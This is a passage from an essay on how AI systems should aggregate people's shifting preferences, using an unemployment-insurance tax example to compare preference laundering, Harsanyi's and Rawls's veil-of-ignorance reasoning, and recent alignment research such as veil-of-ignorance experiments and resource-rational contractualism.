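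Ordinary inconsistency is also a serious problem for any single person. If each answer typically varies by 3 points for no reason, an estimate built from four answers, like the 6 points for need, typically varies by

√(4 × 3²) = 6 points

so it could easily be chance. Averaged over 100 people, the error falls to 0.6 points. The comparisons of furloughed and unemployed workers, and of Danes who heard about distant layoffs, also separate need from risk only for groups. Applying a group's average to Dana would be a mistake, since many people who lose their jobs don't change their view of welfare at all.

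The rule removes self-interest from Dana's shift but not from the 4% she started with, and better data wouldn't fix that. A worker who wants low taxes while she is paying them is also looking after herself. A fairer rule would discount self-interest in both views. Her answers about the distant country, 8% and 11%, are the closest the table comes to this, and they are only 3 points apart instead of 16.

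If those 3 points are a change in her idea of fairness, the rule doesn't cover them. The change isn't new information, because no fact about the labour market could show whether people deserve to keep what they earn. It isn't self-interest in the usual sense either, since she applies it where she gains nothing. She may have adopted it because it suited her, but that wouldn't make it wrong, just as enslaved people's interest in abolition was no argument against abolition.

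Whether a person keeps the view after her fortunes change again is better evidence. If Dana drops her new idea of fairness as soon as she finds a job, it is hard to believe she had discovered something about justice. If she keeps it for years even though it costs her money in taxes, it should count at least as much as the view it replaced. To test this, a researcher would need to repeat the Spanish game with the same people before a layoff, while they are out of work, and well after they have returned to work. Until then, a designer has no good reason to discard either view of fairness, and would have to average them or ask Dana which she trusts.

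### Asking which view she would defer to

Dana could decide for herself which of her views an AI should follow when they conflict. This respects her autonomy without tying her to what she wants today. Goodin similarly argues in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* that if a person wishes she didn't have a certain preference, ignoring it respects another of her preferences.

The rule gives a clear result only if she gives the same answer in both situations. While employed, she might say she would trust her laid-off self, who would know what unemployment is like, and after a layoff she might agree. But she might instead favor whichever view she holds at the time, and then the rule doesn't tell the designer which one to count.

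A preference about one's preferences can also be the more distorted of the two. Colburn recounts the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. Her reluctance seems closer to her own judgment than her wish to be obedient does. Similarly, a laid-off man who was taught that accepting help is shameful might defer to the view he held in good times, even though his own experience gives him reason to doubt it. Pettigrew also objects to giving such higher-order preferences a veto over everything else a person values.

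Waiting to see which view a person later approves of has the same flaw as the final reward objective. Pettigrew takes up L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's point that a person may later approve of a nudge (a small push towards one choice) only because it changed her values.

Asking Dana what makes a view worth following may work better than asking her to choose between her own views. She might say she would trust someone who knows the real odds, has been out of work and isn't panicking. She could give that answer both with and without a job, even though her preferred tax rate differs between the two. The description fits her fairly well a few months after she has found a new job.

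### From one person to many

If an AI discounts one of Dana's views in favour of another, she still has some say. But across a population, discounting the views of people who have lost their jobs shifts influence from them to people who haven't.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what politics is for. Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* distinguishes two frameworks. In one, the aim is to treat people fairly when they disagree, and neither side is right or wrong. In the other, political questions have better and worse answers, and the concern is the community that has to live with the result. Dana's interest should count in the first framework, but in the second it may be a reason to treat her judgment with caution, as a court does with a witness who stands to gain. A tax to help the unemployed raises both kinds of question, because how long job searches last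 has a right answer, while how to share the cost may not.

Goodin makes the best-known case for laundering preferences, which means leaving some of them out before adding up what people want. He contrasts this with rights, which block certain results whatever people want. Laundering needn't exclude anyone, because every person still counts even if some of her preferences don't. He also thinks voters launder some of their own preferences. One vote almost never decides an election, so voting for personal gain is nearly pointless, and so people vote for what they think is right. He cites American research in which voters responded to the national economy rather than their own finances.

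That can't be a full account, because the layoffs and lottery prizes described earlier changed people's views on welfare and taxes. Goodin's main argument for official laundering also doesn't extend easily to people like Dana. He is mostly concerned with preferences such as sadism and racism, and he argues that a government insults the victims by taking such preferences into account. A government insults nobody by counting a laid-off worker's wish for a better benefit, and she is more likely to feel insulted if it ignores that wish.

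*Bleaching preferences* (2011) argues instead that public deliberation should include self-interested preferences, and notes that people vote for both selfish and public-spirited reasons. Self-interested statements are also useful evidence. If people didn't say what a tax would do to their own households, a parliament would know less about its effects.

The tax rate an AI arrives at depends on whose self-interest it discounts. In a society of people like Dana, the average of everyone's answers is 5.6%. If an AI replaced only the laid-off people's answers with what they had wanted before they lost their jobs, the average would fall to 4%, the rate that the employed majority already favours. If it instead used everyone's answers about the distant country, which discounts self-interest on both sides, the average would rise to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 11% = 8.3%.

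An AI that discounts only the laid-off person's view wrongs her, because it gives her less than an equal say when the decision matters most to her and doesn't discount the self-interest of people with jobs. Doing this without telling her would also wrong her, because she couldn't object or explain herself. If she asks an assistant to help her write to her representative, it should put her case as she sees it. But an AI that advises a government may reasonably look for a view that doesn't depend on who gains, provided that it treats everyone's self-interest alike, publishes the original answers beside the adjusted ones and doesn't interfere with the vote.

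### Starting from values or roles

These judgments already depend on the AI's job, and some researchers think alignment should start with that job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from deeper values and reasons. They point out that raters who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than stating what they want for themselves. In their view, an AI should meet standards suited to its role, and everyone with a stake in the AI should help negotiate them.

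The ideal they describe for a general-purpose assistant fits Dana's case well. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what she wants or pretend a hard choice has an obvious answer. It helps her make an informed decision, lets her values change without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. In practice, it might tell her that one worker in ten is out of work each year, show her what a 4% and a 20% tax would pay, and remind her that she once held the other view. It would then leave the decision to her, so it wouldn't need a formula to weight her two opinions.

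*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a ranking of options records what people prefer but not why. It argues that laundering can't supply the reasons, because deciding which preferences to remove takes a judgment from outside those preferences. This applies to the rule of keeping information and discounting self-interest, since nothing in Dana's 4% or 20% shows that self-interest should count for less. The paper proposes that AI systems represent values together with the reasons behind them, so they can distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or drift. It acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical.

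Recording people's reasons would help, because Dana's two rates may come from the same value. She may have always thought that people should be protected from bad luck, and learned only how common it is. But hardship can change values as well as preferences, as it seems to have done among the Spanish participants who became unemployed. An AI that had learned their values instead of their preferences would still have had to choose between their old values and their new ones.

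Standards for roles face a similar difficulty when the role involves setting or recommending a tax. An adviser can't stay neutral between 4% and 20% if it has to propose a number. The people who negotiate its standards also have their own economic circumstances, and in an ordinary year nine in ten of them would have jobs. Negotiating in both good and bad years, and including people who have recently gone back to work, would make the standards depend less on when people wrote them.

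## Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is another way to keep the result from depending on who currently has a job. Behind it, Dana knows how the tax works and how many people are out of work, but not whether she is one of them. The earlier average of 5.6%, by contrast, combined the answers of people who knew what they stood to gain.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, distinguishes a person's personal preferences from her moral ones. A wealthy capitalist who favours capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, from the best-off to the worst-off.

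In a society of n people, each place then has a probability of 1/n. Harsanyi assumes that a rational person maximises expected utility. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person who lives with it, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With equal chances it comes to

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is also the average utility of the whole society. So a chooser who cares only about herself, but doesn't know who she is, picks whatever is best for people on average.

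Until now, Dana's scheme has paid out everything it collected. Suppose instead that half of the tax goes to administration. Of every ten people, nine pay 100t each and the tenth receives 450t.

A chooser who cared only about average income would set the tax at zero, because every 2 taken from workers gives only 1 to people without jobs. But money matters more to people who have little of it. If utility is the logarithm of income, the best tax rate again equals the risk of being out of work, which is 10%. At that rate, workers keep 90 and people without jobs get 45.

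Someone who disliked risk more might have a utility of −1/income. A fall from 50 to 25 then hurts twice as much as a fall from 100 to 50, whereas under the logarithm the two hurt equally. This person chooses t to maximise

−0.9 / (100(1 − t)) − 0.1 / (450t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives t/(1 − t) = √(10/405), or about 0.157, so t is about 13.6%. Workers keep 86.4 and people without jobs get 61.1.

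### Protecting the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls didn't want people behind the veil to use probabilities. He concluded that they would follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds two arguments for this in the book. People behind the veil are choosing for an entire life, so they have good reason to be very averse to risk, and they have no sound basis for judging their chances of ending up in any particular position.

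In Dana's scheme, a higher tax helps the worst-off until people without jobs have as much as workers do. That happens when 100(1 − t) = 450t, which gives a tax of 18.2% and leaves everyone with 81.8.

The table shows how the rate changes with attitude to risk. Relative risk aversion is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/income.

| What the chooser maximises | Tax rate | Income in work | Income out of work | Average income |
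|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 0% | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Average utility, risk aversion 1 | 10% | 90 | 45 | 85.5 |
| Average utility, risk aversion 2 | 13.6% | 86.4 | 61.1 | 83.9 |
| Average utility, risk aversion 5 | 16.2% | 83.8 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| The lowest income | 18.2% | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Arrow proves that, in general, as people become more averse to risk, the arrangement with the highest average utility gets closer to the one that is best under Rawls's rule. The two rules differ in this example only because half of the tax is lost. If none were lost, Rawls and anyone who disliked risk at all would choose 10%, which would give everyone 90.

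The rate also depends on how common unemployment is. If one person in five were out of work, risk aversion of 1 would give 20%, risk aversion of 2 would give 26.1%, and Rawls's rule would give 33.3%. If one in twenty were out of work, the rates would be 5%, 6.9% and 9.5%. Rawls's choosers ignore their own chance of losing a job, but the number of people without jobs still affects their choice because it determines how many people must share the money.

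None of these calculations takes into account whether Dana has a job this year. A designer who used them would need a labour-market statistic, an estimate of how much of the tax is lost, and Dana's attitude to risk.

Applying Rawls's rule to a single year is a simplification, because he meant it to apply to whole lives. If everyone faces the same risk each year, the worst-off people over a lifetime are the few who keep losing their jobs, and a scheme designed for them might pay more to people who have been out of work before.

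### How each side answers the other

Harsanyi thinks the maximin rule is irrational. Someone who followed it would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. He thinks the rule is no better as a principle of justice. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's principle would require giving the drug to the patient with cancer because he is worse off.

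Rawls replied that his principle applies to large institutions, not to a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a health service deciding how to treat hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice as the doctor.

Dana's tax is large enough to count as an institution, and it raises a similar problem. If nine tenths of the tax were lost, each person without a job would receive only 90t. Rawls's rule would then set a tax of 52.6% and leave everyone with 47.4. Compared with a 10% tax, nine workers would each lose about 43 so that the tenth person could gain about 38. The more of the tax is lost, the higher the tax his rule sets. But average utility with a risk aversion of 1 also does badly here, because it keeps the tax at 10% and leaves people without jobs with 9. Many would find that as hard to defend as a tax of 52.6%.

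Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If a person must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if he loses, her choice shows which outcome she thinks is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, someone who plans only for the worst is acting as if the worst were nearly certain. Rawls objects to probabilities that have no evidence behind them. That objection is weaker for unemployment insurance in an existing country, where records show how many people lose their jobs.

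Rawls also objected that utilities of this kind mainly reflect how much people like to gamble, which should have no bearing on justice. Harsanyi replied that they show how much things matter to people. In his view, a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 does so because he badly wants $1,000 and hardly cares about $5. Neither position fully settles Dana's case. A nervous person and a person with expensive medical needs might both want a 14% tax, and the second arguably has a better claim to it.

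In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that his standard of fairness is very different from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that his reasons for the standard don't depend on the rule. This would weaken Harsanyi's example of the plane, but not the one about the antibiotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains that Rawls meant an agreement among all the members of a society, not one person's judgment. An agreement has to be acceptable to whoever ends up worst off, whereas a person choosing only for herself can accept a gamble.

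For these reasons, Moehler's *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) denies that either philosopher simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. Philosophers still disagree about the equal-chance assumption. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* replies to Lara Buchak, who bases a modified utilitarianism on a version of the assumption that Weithman calls untenable.

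A designer can set bounds on the rate without settling the dispute. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a practical approximation for taxes and says a rate calculated from it should be an upper limit. In Dana's scheme, no degree of risk aversion gives more than 18.2%. If people are at least as averse to risk as logarithmic utility implies, the rate lies between 10% and 18.2%, whichever philosopher is right. The 4% Dana prefers in good times and the 20% she prefers in bad times both fall outside that range.

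People who believe that everyone is entitled to what they create have a more basic objection to the method. Arrow points out that Rawls never considers their principle and treats everything a society has, including people's skills, as a common pool to share out. Arrow himself rejects the principle, but he found it hard to persuade his economics students that it wasn't self-evident. People behind the veil can still agree to let workers keep most of their pay to encourage work, but not because a particular worker earned it, since nobody there knows who earned what.

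The veil is therefore not neutral about one of the views that hardship seems to change. The Spanish participants who became unemployed largely stopped giving more to people who had earned more. Asking everyone to choose behind a veil pushes employed people towards the same position. A designer who uses the method should admit that it rests on a view of fairness that many meritocrats and libertarians would reject.

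### Whether people can choose this way

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began testing the veil of ignorance in the 1980s. They asked small groups of students to discuss several principles for distributing income and agree on one. Each student then received money according to a randomly assigned place in a distribution that fitted the group's principle. Hardly any groups chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Most wanted the highest possible average income with a guaranteed minimum, a type of principle that *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes as a hybrid of a welfare floor and maximisation.

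For Dana, a guaranteed minimum means choosing the lowest tax that pays for it, because average income falls as the tax rises. A minimum of 30 requires a tax of 6.7%, and a minimum of 60 requires 13.3%. The groups' favourite principle thus leaves open the hardest question, which is how high to set the minimum.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used Harsanyi's version, asking people to imagine an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma, such as whether to take a scarce treatment from one patient to save several others. People who did this exercise were then more willing to save the larger number. Everyone who loses in these dilemmas suffers the same harm, so a person with an equal chance of being anyone naturally favours the larger group. In choices about income, by contrast, one person's small loss may pay for another's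 large gain.

Weidinger and her co-authors applied the veil to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four people who harvested trees for money. The researchers assigned the fields at random, and some had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. It could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew their field when they chose.

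After the round, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle she would choose next time. They were most interested in people whose original principle had helped them in the first field but wouldn't in the second, because those people had a selfish reason to switch.

The odds ratios in the table compare participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would turn an even split into about 72 to 28.

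| Study | Version | People analysed | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping a choice despite a selfish reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | 196 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

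The other players were bots in every study, although only the participants in study 4 knew it. The 9.3 figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the larger studies are a better guide. In study 5, participants saw charts of the results but no description in words, and the veil had no clear effect. Some of the veil's effect in the other studies may therefore have come from the word "disadvantaged".

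Weidinger and colleagues present the results as support for Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's. But Harsanyi recommends the highest average utility, not the largest harvest. In Dana's scheme, average income is highest with no tax, while average utility is highest with a tax of at least 10% for anyone with a risk aversion of 1 or more. Someone choosing as Harsanyi recommends could therefore, in principle, also have told the AI to help people with poor fields. However, the most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50, and few people are so poor that the first 50p matters much more to them than the last. Most of the participants who chose to help the worst-off must have had a reason other than ordinary risk aversion.

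The researchers think people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off because it was fairer. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5% and their political orientation for 2.5% at most. This probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and fairness is the obvious reason to give for helping the disadvantaged. Fairness also doesn't easily explain study 4, in which people who knew they were playing with bots still chose to help the worst-off more often when they didn't know their own field, even though bots can't be treated unfairly. An earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, suggests that fairness and attitudes to risk both matter. People behind a veil gave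 more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

The evidence on whether choices last is encouraging but easy to overstate. In study 2, 66% of people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle when it no longer suited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. But many in the second group had probably chosen the principle because they had a poor field, then switched for the same selfish reason when they got a good one. The gap may therefore reflect selfish choices by people who knew their position, rather than stronger commitment among those who chose behind the veil. Of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil, only 29% kept that principle when it stopped suiting them, compared with 33% of those who had known their position.

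The second choice was also hypothetical, and it came within minutes of the first. Dana would face a much harder test if she chose 13.6% behind a veil and then paid it for nine years. In a longer experiment, researchers could have people choose a rate for a scheme with real money, tell them their positions, and let them vote on the rate again every month.

### How past fortune affects a choice behind the veil

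A person behind the veil doesn't know her position, but her past still shapes her attitudes. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) studied American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Recent returns had more influence than distant ones, particularly on younger people.

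If a layoff has a similar effect, it will also change what Dana chooses behind the veil. Suppose it raises her risk aversion from 1 to 2. Given the same facts about unemployment, she chooses 10% before the layoff and 13.6% after it. Her answers are 3.6 points apart instead of 16, so the veil removes most, but not all, of the difference. The size of the increase in risk aversion is invented, and Malmendier and Nagel studied investments, not unemployment insurance.

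They also found that people who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about future returns. Some of the caution they observed may therefore come from beliefs about how likely losses are. A designer can correct those beliefs by telling everyone that one worker in ten is out of work each year, provided people believe the figure.

Rawls himself would make the veil thicker. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, his choosers don't know their psychological dispositions either, so they wouldn't know whether they were cautious. This works in a thought experiment, but a real person can't set aside her caution by deciding to. If she could, she would have no way to choose between 10% and 13.6%, because they differ only in the attitude to risk behind them. The maximin rule gives an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, but Arrow's proof shows that extreme caution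 leads to the same answer.

For Harsanyi, to imagine being another person, the chooser must imagine having that person's tastes as well as their income. He argues that this is possible because the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so if she had another person's biological inheritance and life history, she would also have their utility function. On this view, Dana should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, cautious or bold, rather than rely only on the caution she has today.

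Suppose half of the people have a risk aversion of 1, half have a risk aversion of 2, and both groups lose their jobs equally often. To add up their utilities, we must decide how much money matters to the more cautious group relative to the less cautious one. The best tax rate is about 12.5% if an extra unit of money matters equally to both groups at an income of 90, and about 11.9% if it matters equally at an income of 45. Switching between these scales changes the best rate by little more than half a percentage point, although the choice is somewhat arbitrary, as Arrow would stress, because he doubts that such comparisons have a clear meaning.

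Arrow raises the deeper worry that people who have lived differently know different things and can't fully pass on what they know. So even if they could forget who they are, they couldn't reach a shared starting point by arguing. A secure worker can learn from statistics how long people search for jobs, but not what the search is like. Interviews with people who have recently gone back to work would help, but wouldn't fully convey it.

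Risk attitudes played a small role in the tree-harvesting studies, which suggests that this carry-over may matter less than it does in Dana's example. But if ideas of fairness determine most choices behind the veil, past fortune can still affect those choices by changing what people consider fair. In the studies from Denmark and Spain, people's ideas of fairness also differed with what had happened to them. Neither study used a veil, so nobody knows whether the participants' choices behind one would have differed too.

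To test whether people's own fortunes still affect their choices behind the veil, a designer could ask them to choose between the pairs of incomes in the table above, once while they have jobs and once after a layoff, giving them the same facts both times. If the answers agree, past fortune isn't distorting the choice much. If they differ, the difference measures how much influence remains despite the veil, and the designer could use the middle of the range or publish both ends.

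### Principles and agreements for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposed the veil as a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. He argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone, and that building the theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagreed. Behind his veil, people know neither their wealth nor their moral beliefs.

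Gabriel thinks people would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that helps run a welfare service. For many kinds of AI, they would probably want safety, a ban on actions that benefit nobody and perhaps opportunities for human control. They might also object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strongest form of this objection would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

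By that standard, a national system that gave Dana a good benefit might still fail, because even an unemployed person in a rich country is far from the worst-off in the world. The veil doesn't settle how many people to include behind it. Gabriel also discusses two alternatives, building on principles that different cultures already share, such as human rights, and letting people vote. He suggests combining the methods. Adding a vote would mean that people who supported a tax had actually accepted it, not just that they would have accepted it behind the veil.

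In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent approach to estimating what people would agree to without bringing them all together. They start from contractualism, the view that people who want different things should follow the rules they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement in every case would take too long, so they want an AI to choose among shortcuts. It could follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation among the people affected. They also mention a choice behind a veil of ignorance as a possible method. For new and important questions that affect many people, the AI might have to bring real people together.

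Their formula for choosing a method m is to maximise the expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C

where each Δu is what one of the N people affected gains from the resulting arrangement, compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing. A slow method is worth using if it improves the agreement by more than it costs.

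The result for Dana's tax depends on when the simulated negotiation takes place. If the people in it know whether they have jobs and care only about this year, nine in ten of them can only lose from the tax, so they agree to nothing. If they negotiate before anyone knows who will lose a job, they are all in the same position, and the best agreement is the rate with the highest expected utility, which is also Harsanyi's answer. An AI that simulated a negotiation among people as they are today would therefore recommend no insurance, unless it also told the negotiators to look many years ahead.

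Levine and colleagues tested their approach on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission when the colleague can't be reached. In half of the cases an ordinary rule gave the right answer, and in the other half everyone would benefit from breaking it. Models told to follow rules did well when the rule was right and badly when it wasn't. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers, which took more computation. Models told to decide first which method the case called for kept high accuracy where the rule was right, and simulated a negotiation more often where it wasn't.

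The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a simulated negotiation would conclude, so it is unsurprising that the models told to simulate one scored best. The hard cases also all had a solution that benefited everyone. A tax that takes from workers this year and gives to people without jobs can benefit everyone only if people look beyond this year, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the models would handle Dana's case.

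Levine and colleagues treat a rule as the stored result of an earlier agreement, which the AI should work out again when circumstances or people's interests and values change. This suits preferences that shift with people's fortunes, but for Dana's tax it matters what has changed. If unemployment rises from 10% to 15%, the AI should recalculate, because people behind a veil with a risk aversion of 1 would raise the tax rate to 15%. If Dana loses her job while the unemployment rate stays the same, her interests change, but people behind the veil would still choose the same tax rate. If a recession makes the whole population more cautious, the AI has to decide whether to use the caution people feel now or the caution they usually feel, which is a smaller version of the original problem of good-times and bad-times views.
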